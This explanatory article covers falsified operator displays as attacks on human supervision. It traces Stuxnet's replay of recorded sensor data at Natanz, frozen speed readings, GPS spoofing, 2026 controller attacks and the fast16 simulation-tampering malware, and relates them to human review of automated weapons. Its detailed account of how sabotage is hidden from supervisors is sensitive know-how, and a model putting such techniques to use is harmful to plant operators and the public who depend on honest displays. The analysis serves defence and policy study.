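# Falsified operator displays as an attack on human supervision, from Stuxnet to automated weapons

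## How a person supervises an automated weapon through a display

Falsifying an operator's display is a way of attacking a machine through the person who supervises it. The attacker makes the screen show a false state of the equipment. The supervisor, who often has no other source of information, then acts on the false picture or sees no reason to act. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while the control room's screens showed readings recorded earlier. People who supervise power grids, water utilities and automated weapons depend on screens in much the same way. An automated weapon is a system in which software finds, selects or tracks targets, whether or not a person must approve the strike.

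An operator is anyone who watches or commands a machine through a display. A reviewer is an operator whose task is to approve, veto or stop what an automated weapon proposes or is already doing. The operator's view is everything the display conveys about the machine and its surroundings, including readings, images, maps, alarms, status lights and written summaries. A display is falsified when an attacker has made that view differ from the true state of the machine or its surroundings, no matter which part of the system the attacker changed.

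In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) describes the interface as the physical link between operator and weapon. The operator uses it to monitor the weapon and to override or deactivate it. When the weapon is controlled remotely, the operator can perceive it only through the interface. A driver whose speedometer breaks can still see the road and hear the engine, but someone flying a drone from another continent can't check the display against what they see and hear directly.

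### Why governments rely on a human reviewer

States have argued for years about which autonomous weapons to ban, but they agree much more readily that humans must keep some control, however autonomous the weapon is. Puscas reports a broad consensus on this among the governments that discuss such weapons under the UN's conventional weapons convention. Human control appeals to them partly because it is easier to settle who is responsible for a strike, and whether it complied with the laws of war, if a person decided on it. American policy, in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, also requires room for human judgment over the use of force.

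There is also a more intuitive reason. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that people imagine the human as someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computerised warning of an American missile launch was false.

In Lima in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). It was the first time the two countries had made that statement, as Biden's national security adviser told reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

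Two years later the subject widened from nuclear launch to military AI in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, back from Donald Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring to both "any military decisions" and "major" operations, which are very different promises. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work in practice.

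These commitments concern whether a person takes part, so a person looking at a false view would satisfy them. Something similar has already happened without an attacker. Keating recounts a CNN report from September 2026 that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an entirely false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with AI's help. Military aircraft were in the air before anyone found the mistake.

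### From the sensor to the eye

Information about a target passes through several steps before it reaches the operator. When an aircraft approaches a Patriot battery, part of the US Army's system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, the radar sends out a pulse and picks up a faint echo, which at first is only a changing voltage. A computer converts this voltage into a distance and a bearing. The pulse travels at the speed of light, so an echo that returns after 0.4 milliseconds comes from an object about 60 kilometres away, and the direction of the beam gives the bearing. A data link then carries the measurements to the computers that interpret them. The link may be a cable for a ground radar, and is usually radio or satellite for a drone.

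Software then joins successive detections into a track, the estimated path of a single object, and labels the track, for example as "aircraft" or "ballistic missile", based on its speed, height and course. The system also sends a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft should answer. After these steps, display software chooses a symbol and a position for the track, and the monitor lights the corresponding pixels. According to MIT Technology Review, the Patriot crew sees the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen.

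A factory has the same chain, but its parts have different names. A gauge measures pressure. A controller, the small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves or motors, turns the measurement into a number. The plant network carries the number to the operator station, where software displays it as a dial or a trend line. Engineers call this last part the human-machine interface, or HMI. It can be a dedicated panel on a single device or a program on an ordinary Windows computer, according to *Human-Machine Interface (HMI)* (2023), an entry in the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques.

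Each step between the antenna's voltage and the icon on the display discards detail. The voltage's noise and ambiguity are lost, and the icon is either shown or not. A false icon therefore looks the same as a true one, and a reviewer who looks at it usually can't tell whether the error arose in the antenna, the link, the labelling software or the graphics.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who worked on the system for over 35 years, traces the F-18 shootdown to a false ballistic missile track produced by electromagnetic interference in the radar. The battery fired, and the interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no missile where one should have been, and locked onto the F-18.

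An Army board decided that there had been enough evidence for the crew to terminate the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, gives Hawley some support. It found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, and that even its closest connection, to its battalion headquarters, was sometimes weak. A crew in that position has little to compare its screen with.

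### What each reviewer needs to see

Patriot operators can do every job that a reviewer can have. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. An operator can also abort an interceptor in flight, which is a brief case of monitoring an action under way with the power to stop it. For a patrolling drone, that monitoring could last for hours.

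| The reviewer's job | If the reviewer does nothing | What the view has to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve each strike | No strike happens | The target's identity and position, the evidence behind its label, who else is nearby, how old the data are |
| Veto within a time limit | The strike goes ahead | All of that, plus the fact that a strike is pending and the time left to stop it |
| Monitor and stop | The action continues | Where the weapon is, what it is doing and in which mode, any departure from the plan, whether a stop command has taken effect |

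A reviewer who approves strikes is "in the loop", and one who vetoes or monitors them is "on the loop". The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* lists three requirements for a reviewer on the loop: situational awareness, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for intervening. A falsified display can remove situational awareness while leaving the other two intact, so that the reviewer has a working abort button but sees no reason to press it.

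The time available often determines whether the reviewer approves engagements or vetoes them. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) put the flight time of Iraq's Al Hussein missile at six to seven minutes and that of the Al Samoud at three to four, and the crew has only what remains after the radar finds the missile. Hawley considers engagements with ballistic missiles too complex and too fast for a person to take part in directly. This speed and complexity push the crew from approving towards vetoing.

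The mode indicator deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a supervisor who is wrong about the mode can fire a weapon by accident. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before the system fired. When the phantom missile appeared, the tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. The equipment had not misreported the mode, but an attacker could set up the same mistake by falsifying a single mode indicator.

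The table's middle column shows how much work an attacker has to do. To get a wrongful strike past a reviewer who must approve it, the attacker needs a convincing false target, because a blank or confusing screen normally produces no approval. If the reviewer only has a veto, or only monitors, it is enough to keep the view unremarkable until the strike is over. (An attacker who wants to prevent a legitimate strike has the opposite problem.)

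### Denial, loss and manipulation of view

The terms security engineers use for attacks on what an operator sees come from industry. In *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, Assante and Lee (2015) sorted the common ways of disrupting a plant into denial, loss and manipulation, and applied each to the operator's view, the controls and the safety systems. MITRE's catalogue defines each term more precisely.

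Denial of view stops status messages from reaching the operator's display until the interference ends. MITRE's *Denial of View* (2020) gives the example of Industroyer, malware that could block the serial connections equipment uses to report its status. While the messages are blocked, the equipment may keep running, possibly in a way the attacker has chosen.

Loss of view is long-lasting, and someone has to go to the equipment to restart it or run it by hand. The aluminium maker Norsk Hydro had to switch to manual operations after ransomware hit some of its production systems. MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020) also lists attacks on American water utilities in 2026, in which intruders changed the passwords on controllers reachable from the internet and the utilities could no longer monitor water towers and pumping stations.

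In a manipulation of view, the display keeps working but shows false information. The process may be in a very different state from the one on the screen, either briefly or for a long time. MITRE's *Manipulation of View* (2020), which lists Stuxnet as an example, warns that operators may then issue commands that cause faults or catastrophic failures.

An attack can alter a screen without being manipulation in this sense. The group CyberAv3ngers once replaced the graphics on the panels of Unitronics industrial controllers with its own image. MITRE classifies this as loss of view, which is reasonable because the owners could no longer read their equipment and almost certainly noticed.

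Manipulation is the worst of these for a supervisor because it is the hardest to notice. A dark screen prompts action, as it did at Norsk Hydro, where staff knew they had to run things by hand, but a false screen that looks normal gives the operator no reason to act. MITRE's *Detection of Manipulation of View* (2025) states that no standard detection method exists, and the catalogue has the same line for denial and for loss. This hardly matters for a dead screen, because the operator is sitting in front of it, but it matters a great deal for a false one. MITRE suggests standby systems against denial and loss but leaves them off its list for manipulation, where it recommends authenticating messages instead. A standby display would not help if it drew on the same false data.

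Assante and Lee rate manipulating an industrial process in a designed way as significantly harder than a simple denial of service, because the attacker must learn the plant in detail and test the attack on similar equipment. Creating a believable false view probably takes some of the same knowledge. Replay, or showing earlier, genuine data as if they were current, spares the attacker from inventing plausible readings.

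The rule about dark screens is harder to apply to weapons. If a reviewer has one minute to veto a strike, a screen that goes blank for that minute lets the strike through, just as a false display would. Designers can prevent this by making the weapon hold fire whenever it loses contact with its reviewer, though holding fire is dangerous if an incoming missile is real. This safeguard only helps against denial and loss. It doesn't help when the reviewer sees a plausible false picture, because the weapon is still in contact with the reviewer.

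### Decoys and falsified displays

A decoy can leave an operator with the same wrong belief as a falsified display, but it does so by changing the scene in front of the camera. If the decoy is an inflatable tank, the camera records it accurately, the link carries the image intact, the software labels it a tank, and the monitor shows what was in front of the lens. With a falsified display, the operator may see a tank when the field is empty, because the attacker has changed the data somewhere between the lens and the monitor.

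Decoys and falsified displays require different defences. Checking that an image arrived unaltered will not expose an inflatable tank, because nobody altered the image. The reviewer needs a different kind of sensor pointed at the same spot, such as a thermal camera, which would show no engine heat. A second camera of the same kind is enough to expose a falsified display, provided its pictures reach the reviewer by a route the attacker does not control.

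Some cases are hard to classify as either decoys or falsified displays. When an attacker broadcasts a false satellite-navigation signal, the operator's map shows the wrong position, even though the landscape is unchanged and the receiver correctly measures the signal reaching its antenna. Patriot's phantom missile was neither a decoy nor a falsified display, since nobody set out to deceive the crew. Its effect was closer to that of a falsified display, because the screen showed a missile that did not exist.

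## What Stuxnet did and what the operators at Natanz saw

The name Stuxnet covers two attacks on the same plant. The earlier one closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges while it replayed a short recording to the control room. The later one changed the centrifuges' speed and hid this by a much simpler method. Popular accounts usually merge the two and describe the recording as hiding the speed changes, which is probably wrong.

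Outsiders have had to reconstruct what the operators saw using the malware's code, Iranian footage of the plant and statements from anonymous officials. Ralph Langner, a control-system security consultant, studied the code and footage for about three years, and his *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) gives the fullest account. *Stuxnet 0.5*, which McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues wrote for the security company Symantec, analyses the oldest known version of the malware and is a second detailed source on the valve attack.

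### A screen of green and grey dots

Natanz enriches uranium, raising the share of the lighter isotope that reactors and bombs need. A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so Iran joined 164 of them into a cascade with 15 stages. Each stage passes slightly enriched gas, the product, in one direction and depleted gas, the tails, in the other. Fresh gas enters at stage 10, the feed stage.

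Iran's centrifuge, the IR-1, goes back to a European design of around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole. It broke constantly. Iran put up with this because its factories could make centrifuges faster than they crashed, and it built a Cascade Protection System to keep the rest of a cascade running when one machine failed. Every centrifuge has a vibration sensor and three fast-acting valves. When a rotor starts to shake, a controller shuts the valves and isolates the machine from the shared pipes. The valves have to close within milliseconds, because a crashing rotor releases a pulse of hot gas that can wreck its neighbours, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). (The institute is a Washington think tank that follows nuclear programmes.)

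The system's monitoring screen showed a dot for each centrifuge in a cascade, green if the machine was running and grey if the valves had isolated it. Grey dots were not unusual. Two appear on a screen in an official press photograph of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008, and Langner remarks that no Western plant manager would have released such a picture. The screen also showed the gas pressure in each stage and a second set of figures, which Langner interprets as the difference between the actual and intended pressure. An operator checking for problems would have looked for a difference that stayed large.

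Isolating several centrifuges in one stage raises the pressure there, because the gas has fewer places to go. Iran therefore fitted every stage with an exhaust valve that vents excess gas into a dump system, which other plants keep for emergencies. A single Siemens S7-417 controller ran this protection for up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges.

All this suited an attacker who wanted more centrifuges to break, because the operators already expected breakage and relied on one system both to contain it and to learn about it.

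### The valve attack

Someone submitted the early variant to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but no antivirus company recognised it as Stuxnet until 2013. It spread in project files for the software that engineers use to program Siemens controllers. An engineer who opened an infected file on a laptop and later connected it to the targeted controller would unknowingly install the attack.

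Once on the controller, the code moved through eight states, which McDonald and colleagues number from 0 to 7.

| State | What the code did |
| --- | --- |
| 0. Wait | Monitored valves and pressures until the cascades had run steadily, which could take about 30 days |
| 1. Record | Stored 21 snapshots of the controller's input signals, one second apart |
| 2. Close centrifuge valves | Began the replay and isolated most of the centrifuges |
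| 3. Take a second reading | Reopened valves at one end of a single cascade to capture a low pressure value for later replay |
| 4. Let pressure rise | Waited for a set pressure or a time limit, for up to about two hours |
| 5. Open auxiliary valves | Opened almost all of a further set of 25 valves, for about three minutes |
| 6. Hold | Kept replaying and blocked every attempt to change a device, for about seven minutes |
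| 7. Reset | Cleared its data and went back to waiting |

The code could leave state 0 only after one cascade had been in operation for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297 days. The auxiliary valves also had to stay still for 300 snapshots in a row. These conditions make sense, since a 21-second recording can pass for two hours of normal operation only if the plant was steady when the code made it. At the upper time limit, the recording would have repeated about 350 times.

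In each of the six cascades it attacked, the code closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges. It left every valve open in the feed stage and closed every valve in the two stages at each end, so gas kept flowing in but could not get out. A true display would have shown two thirds of the centrifuge dots turning grey. The operators' screens instead repeated the dots and pressures from the 21 seconds before the attack began.

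The institute calculated that the rising pressure would bring the gas to the point where it would begin to freeze onto the rotor. Gas at the wall of a spinning IR-1 is normally at about 20 to 30 torr (the atmosphere is at 760), and at room temperature uranium hexafluoride turns solid at about 130. One of the conditions that ended state 4 was a pressure near the feed stage of more than five times the expected value, and five times 20 to 30 is 100 to 150 torr. An uneven layer of solid would unbalance the rotor and could break it. The valves that opened in state 5 probably then emptied the cascade into the dump system.

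Analysts disagree about how much destruction the attackers wanted. McDonald and colleagues stress that significant damage could occur at the pressure the code waited for. Langner believes the attackers took great care to avoid a catastrophe. If the gas had solidified throughout, hundreds of centrifuges per controller would have failed together, and Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. Langner thinks the aim was to strain the rotors so they would break early, though not necessarily during the attack. The time limits and the constant monitoring of pressure support his view, but the cut-off was so close to the freezing point that the attackers had little margin for error.

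### Why the alarms stayed silent

A controller repeatedly copies the signals from its sensors into a table in memory, runs its program on that table, and sends the resulting commands to the valves and motors. Stuxnet switched off the automatic copying and did the copying itself. Between attacks it passed on the true signals, so the plant behaved normally. During an attack it filled the table with recorded signals and discarded the program's commands.

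The plant's own program therefore kept running throughout. The pressure readings it received were all within limits, so it raised no alarm. The operator station used data from the same controller, so any alarms in the display software stayed silent too. The Langner Group, Langner's consultancy, described this as denial of control combined with denial of view. MITRE's term for the second part is manipulation of view.

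The recording took up so much of the controller's time that the attackers had to turn off the alarm for an overlong cycle, as The Langner Group found in the code. An operator who ordered a valve to open during the attack would presumably have seen no response, since the signals on the screen dated from before the order. An operator who only watched the screen did not have this clue that the display was false.

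False inputs to the main controller were still not enough, because each stage had a small pressure controller that directly operated its exhaust valve. This controller read the stage's sensor and opened the valve when the pressure passed a threshold. Without interference, these controllers would have vented the gas and stopped the attack.

Langner suggests, "with some uncertainty", that Stuxnet de-calibrated the sensors. A pressure sensor's electrical signal is never quite proportional to the pressure, so engineers store a correction in the pressure controller that maps each signal to a pressure. If an attacker overwrites the correction, the controller can convert every signal, however high, into a normal reading, and the valve stays closed. The attackers needed to de-calibrate six more sensors, at the points where gas enters and leaves the cascade, because those would otherwise have registered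 dangerous pressures, shut the main feed and set off an alarm.

These pressure controllers have small displays on their front panels. If Langner is right about the de-calibration, a technician who distrusted the control room and went to read a panel would probably have found a normal pressure there too, because the panel took its figure from the same altered correction.

### The later variant and its frozen readings

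The version that made Stuxnet famous appeared in 2009 and attacked the Centrifuge Drive System, which controls rotor speed. A smaller Siemens controller, the S7-315, set the speed for each cascade by sending instructions to frequency converters, which are power supplies that determine how fast a motor turns.

The attack ran about once a month and alternated between two routines. In one, the code commanded the rotors to speed up from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. In the other, it commanded them to slow to 120 and speed back up, over 50 minutes. Albright and Stricker (2010) calculated in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters* that at the higher speed the wall of an IR-1 rotor would move at 443 metres per second, about the limit for its aluminium. In the second routine, a rotor passes through critical speeds on the way down and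 back up, and the vibration at each one can break it.

The code commanded those speeds, but the machines may never have reached them. The malware set one make of converter to accelerate by 0.3525 hertz (revolutions per second) every second, which adds about 317 hertz in 15 minutes. A rotor starting at 1,007 or 1,064 hertz, the two operating speeds that officials had mentioned, would reach 1,324 or 1,381 hertz, short of the commanded 1,410 hertz (84,600 revolutions per minute). Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), who made this calculation in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, add that such speeds might still be destructive. They also estimate that the slow-down routine might have reduced the speed by less than 200 hertz in the time allowed.

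To hide this, the later variant suspended the plant's program on the controller. Display software reads the frequency converters' speed from the controller's memory, not from the converters themselves, and the plant's program keeps that number up to date. With the program suspended, the number stayed at the normal speed from before the attack.

This worked because the converters hold rotor speed constant, so operators expect to see the same figure all day. Stage pressures vary and need adjusting, so frozen pressure readings would have been more likely to attract attention. Langner adds that the valve attack's recording routine would not have worked on the smaller controller.

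### Where Symantec's account differs

The February 2011 edition of Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* also reports that the speed attack halted the controller's original program, but it adds that the malware recorded the earlier operating frequencies and played them back to WinCC, Siemens's operator-station software, during the sabotage. The malware did this by substituting its own version of the library file that handled all of the Windows computer's communication with the controller.

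Langner says the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet is that the speed attack recorded and replayed signals. He means the recording of input signals inside the controller, whereas the replay Symantec describes happens on the Windows computer, so both accounts could be correct. If so, the replay would have been largely redundant, because the controller's stale memory already contained normal speeds. It is also uncertain whether Natanz used WinCC to monitor the drives. Langner found no WinCC screen in any footage of the control rooms, though there may have been panels inside the cascade hall.

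The operator sees a normal speed in both accounts, but they differ on where the falsification happens, which affects how it can be detected. If the stale number originates in the controller, even an uninfected computer on a sound network can display the wrong speed.

Symantec and the Langner Group had earlier disagreed about whether the valve attack in the later variant ever ran. Symantec found that a function was missing from its code and concluded that it never did. The Langner Group's *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update* (2011) called it implausible that the attackers had deliberately disabled their best work, and said that nobody knew whether the attack had run at Natanz. The discovery of the complete early variant resolved most of the disagreement by showing that the valve attack came first and that its code in the later variant was left over. Langner had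 originally assumed the reverse order because a progression from the simple attack to the complex one seemed natural.

### The stolen certificates

The early variant could spread only through the engineers' project files. The later one also copied itself through USB sticks and local networks, using several Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched. It also used stolen digital certificates. Software companies sign their programs with such certificates, and Windows treats a valid signature on a driver (a program that runs deep inside the operating system) as proof of where the driver came from.

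The June 2009 version had unsigned drivers. On 25 January 2010 the attackers signed a driver with a certificate belonging to Realtek, a Taiwanese chip maker. A second driver, signed with a certificate belonging to another chip company, JMicron, turned up on 17 July 2010. Verisign, which had issued both certificates, revoked Realtek's on 16 July and JMicron's on 22 July. Because the two companies' offices are close together, Symantec suspects that someone physically entered them to steal the certificates.

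The signatures were mathematically valid, so a computer that checked them would have accepted the malware. But together the exploits and certificates also made the later variant conspicuous. VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus firm, reported it in June 2010. By then, the plainer valve attack had been in a public collection for two and a half years without being recognised.

### What could have given it away

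Langner thinks that staff in the cascade hall should eventually have heard the speed attack. Slowing 164 centrifuges from 63,000 revolutions per minute almost to a standstill changes the noise in the room, and the malware may have synchronised up to six cascades. But the staff wore protective headsets. Albright and colleagues also estimate that the speed dropped by less than 200 hertz, which is under a fifth of the normal speed. A drop of that size would have lowered the pitch without making the hall quiet, which weakens Langner's argument further.

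An engineer with a laptop had a better chance of detecting the attack. The speed attack kept the controller's own program from running for up to an hour. Langner considers this so crude that the engineering software's diagnostic functions would sooner or later have exposed it. But the attackers had also falsified what engineers saw. When someone used an infected laptop to inspect the controller's program, Stuxnet's replacement library returned a clean copy and left the added blocks off the list. Symantec notes that the changes were easy to recognise from an uninfected computer. An infected WinCC station also queried its controllers every five seconds for data that should not have been there. Langner's team saw this traffic in its laboratory and says that a proper inspection would have revealed it within hours.

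The most obvious sign was that centrifuges kept breaking. The speed attack left the Cascade Protection System alone, so if rotors failed, its screen would have shown the new grey dots correctly. The operators could see that centrifuges were failing, but every reading that might explain why looked normal.

The evidence for how the operators at Natanz reacted comes mainly from *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), a *New York Times* article. It draws on unnamed American, European and Israeli officials, who describe Stuxnet as a joint American and Israeli operation. According to these officials, intercepted communications showed that the Iranians were mystified. The attackers had hoped the Iranians would blame bad parts or incompetence, and Iran did dismiss some people. When a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians shut down whole groups of 164 to look for sabotage.

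Sanger also reports that, according to talk at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Iranians came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. This is second-hand, and Sanger gives no date for it. If it is true, the operators had worked out that the display was the problem without knowing what was wrong with it. A person in the hall could report noise or a crash, but everyone still depended on the sensors for gas pressure.

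### How much the attackers had to know

The early variant checked that it was in the right plant by reading engineers' labels for valves and sensors in the project files. It looked for names that contained a module number from A21 to A28, a cascade identifier, and a position that fitted the 15 stages of an IR-1 cascade. It then rated the 18 cascades it found and attacked the six it rated highest.

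The attackers had some information that even the IAEA's inspectors lacked. Officials close to the agency told Albright and colleagues that Iran had never declared which frequency converters it used at the plant, or let inspectors see the control equipment closely enough to identify the controllers. Officials told Sanger that the attackers first planted a program that mapped the plant's computers and sent back the results, and then tested the malware on centrifuges of the same type, some of which Libya had surrendered in 2003. Langner considers such tests indispensable, and argues that they must have used real uranium hexafluoride because empty centrifuges respond quite differently.

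The attackers needed this knowledge mainly to cause subtle damage, since the replay required hardly any. The Langner Group points out that the routine for recording and replaying inputs is not specific to centrifuges and would work on a car factory or a chemical plant. An attacker who copied it and then changed outputs at random could not expect to destroy a turbine, but could cause a lot of trouble while the screens looked normal. Langner nevertheless estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into disguising the attack.

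### What happened to the centrifuges

Albright and colleagues found the best evidence of damage in the IAEA's quarterly inspection reports. In June 2009, 12 of the 18 cascades in the plant's module A26 were enriching uranium. By November, only six were. By the agency's February 2010 report, Iran had disconnected 11 of the cascades, which together held 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692 installed, presumably because they had broken.

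Losses of this size were unusual even for the IR-1, which could fail at a rate of ten per cent a year, according to officials close to the IAEA. The timing also fits Stuxnet, since the first known infections with the speed variant date from June 2009. But Albright and colleagues called their assessment preliminary and considered other causes. A batch of badly made centrifuges could have failed together, although it would be odd for them to have run so long first.

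The institute grew more confident over the following year. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reported that in February 2011 the institute called the attack's effect "significant". TradeArabia, however, quoted the same analysis as saying that Stuxnet had not even delayed Iran's accumulation of enriched uranium. By October 2011, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) was stating as fact that the malware had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

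The officials Sanger cites also give a figure of nearly 1,000 centrifuges, but they date the loss to the summer of 2010, after Stuxnet had become public. The inspection records date the removals at least six months earlier and are more reliable on this point.

There is even less evidence about the valve attack. The institute calculated that it could have destroyed up to 30 centrifuges in a cascade, or about 18 per cent, if the feed stage survived. Up to 20 per cent of the centrifuges crashed during the plant's first phase of operation. The similarity is suggestive, but the institute concedes that incompetent operation could explain the crashes equally well.

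Iranian leaders played the matter down. Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges", and the head of the atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, said that Iran had caught the virus before it could do harm. Sanger reports that the American government estimated the delay to Iran's programme at 18 months to two years, though some experts inside and outside the government doubted this. Langner estimates the delay at two years.

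Yet Langner also warns that any of the problems visible in the inspection reports could, in theory, have had a cause other than Stuxnet. The code shows what the attackers intended, but establishing what they achieved would require knowing how many controllers at Natanz were infected, and that number is not public.

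## Where an operator's view can be falsified

Stuxnet falsified the view at Natanz mainly inside the controllers, but an attacker can do it at any step from the sensor to the operator's screen. The choice of step determines who is fooled, because equipment after that step receives false data while equipment before it still has the true data. A false reading introduced at a sensor reaches the controller, the alarms, the logs and every screen in the building. If the attacker alters only one monitor, the person in front of it is misled, but a colleague at the next desk can still see the real readings.

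### The sensor

An attacker can easily deceive satellite navigation without touching the sensor, using only a transmitter within radio range. Most small drones depend on GPS alone to follow a route, and civilian GPS signals are not encrypted, as Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*.

The clearest demonstration came in June 2013, when Todd Humphreys and a team from the University of Texas at Austin carried a small transmitter aboard a 65-metre yacht, the *White Rose of Drachs*. They sent faint false GPS signals to the yacht's antennas and slowly made them stronger than the real ones. The navigation system then showed the yacht drifting off course, and the crew corrected for a drift that had not happened. The electronic chart showed the yacht holding a straight line, but its wake had a visible bend.

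Anyone on board could have seen from the ship's wake that the chart was wrong, but a drone operator on another continent can't look outside the aircraft to check the display.

### The controller

Because the controller also supplies the numbers on the operator station, anyone who can rewrite its program can cause damage and hide it at the same time. Doing this at Natanz required detailed knowledge of the plant. In 2026, attackers carried out a cruder version at American plants over the open internet.

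The FBI, the National Security Agency and five other American agencies described the campaign in a joint advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (AA26-097A, 2026), which they published in April and expanded in July. Since at least March, a group that the agencies call Iranian-affiliated had been disrupting controllers at local governments, water utilities and energy companies. The group looked for misconfigured controllers that anyone could reach from the internet, and connected to them from rented servers using the manufacturers' programming software. It copied the project files, which hold a controller's program and settings, then changed or deleted parts of the program and manipulated the data on operators' displays.

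Some of these changes disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so a system could become unsafe without warning the operators. At one victim, the attackers installed a project file that kept the existing logic for the downstream equipment but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. Nobody has much reason to read the program while the plant still works. With the alarm logic disabled, the operator sees the same empty alarm list as on a normal day, so the attacker doesn't need to falsify that part of the screen.

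The seven agencies confirm that a few victims suffered operational disruption and financial loss. The campaign shows that attackers can reach displays and alarms at working plants. But the agencies have not published the false readings or said how long operators believed them, so outsiders can't judge how convincing the false displays were.

CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, has improved its methods quickly. In a campaign that began in November 2023, it compromised at least 75 devices and replaced panel graphics with its own image. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises findings by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 that the group now rewrites control logic and fakes the values operators see. The group spent 18 months setting up more than 65 servers with legitimate engineering software, so its traffic looked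 like an engineer's normal session. Between March and June 2026, it added tools for another family of equipment to one server in Switzerland every month.

Jones (2026) reported in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* that by August the attacks had increased support for stricter oversight of utilities and more money to protect them. The attacks have continued, and on 4 December Geller (2026) reported in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* that researchers now consider the group a larger concern because it has expanded its capabilities.

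Weapons contain industrial controllers too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, gives the example of a warship that uses them to run its engines and fire suppression. According to its 2018 report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, Pentagon officials told the auditors that the offices buying weapons may not know which controllers are inside them. A warship's engine controllers should not be reachable from the public internet, so an attacker would need another way in. But an office that doesn't know a controller is there is unlikely to check its program.

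### The computation

An operator's display includes values that software calculates and no sensor measures. Someone reviewing a strike may have to rely on a predicted impact point or an estimate of how far the blast will reach. If an attacker corrupts the calculation, the result is wrong even when the sensors, network and monitor all work correctly.

The earliest known malware of this kind is fast16, whose main components date from the summer of 2005. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) was the first public analysis of it. Someone had uploaded a copy to a malware-scanning service almost ten years earlier, but hardly any antivirus product flagged it. The name had also appeared in a list leaked from the National Security Agency in 2017, with the advice "Nothing to see here – carry on". The list covered software that the agency's hackers might find on a target's computer.

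When Windows loaded certain engineering programs, the malware changed a few of their instructions as they moved from disk into memory. SentinelOne matched the malware's search patterns to several simulation packages. Symantec then confirmed two targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate car crashes and explosions, among other things.

Symantec also concluded that the tampering targeted simulations of nuclear weapons. *Fast16* reports that the main routines acted only on simulations involving high explosives, and only once the simulated material reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and it reaches 30 only when explosives crush it from all sides, as in a nuclear bomb. An engineer who used the same program to simulate car crashes would never have triggered these routines.

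In LS-DYNA, the malware reduced the calculated stresses in the material, which represent its pressure, along a slope. At a density of 30 it left the true value alone, and at 60 it would have left only 1 per cent. For a density *ρ* between those two, the share of the true value that remained was

1 − 0.99 × (*ρ* − 30) / 30.

At a density of 33, this comes to about 90 per cent. Symantec ran a simulation up to that density, and the simulated uranium compressed more than it should have. The slope matters because an engineer would notice a sudden drop in a pressure curve but may mistake a slightly early bend for normal physical behaviour.

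An engineer who distrusts a calculation will usually run it again on another computer. fast16 could defeat this check because it copied itself to other Windows machines on the same local network, mostly through weak or default administrator passwords, and could install the same alteration there. SentinelOne concludes that the attackers wanted every computer in a facility to produce equivalent wrong answers. The second result would then have agreed with the first, and the engineer would have trusted both more.

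This protection had gaps. fast16 did not spread beyond the local network, and it did not install itself on computers where it found any of 18 common security products. A machine in another building, or one with a commercial firewall, could therefore have given the right answer.

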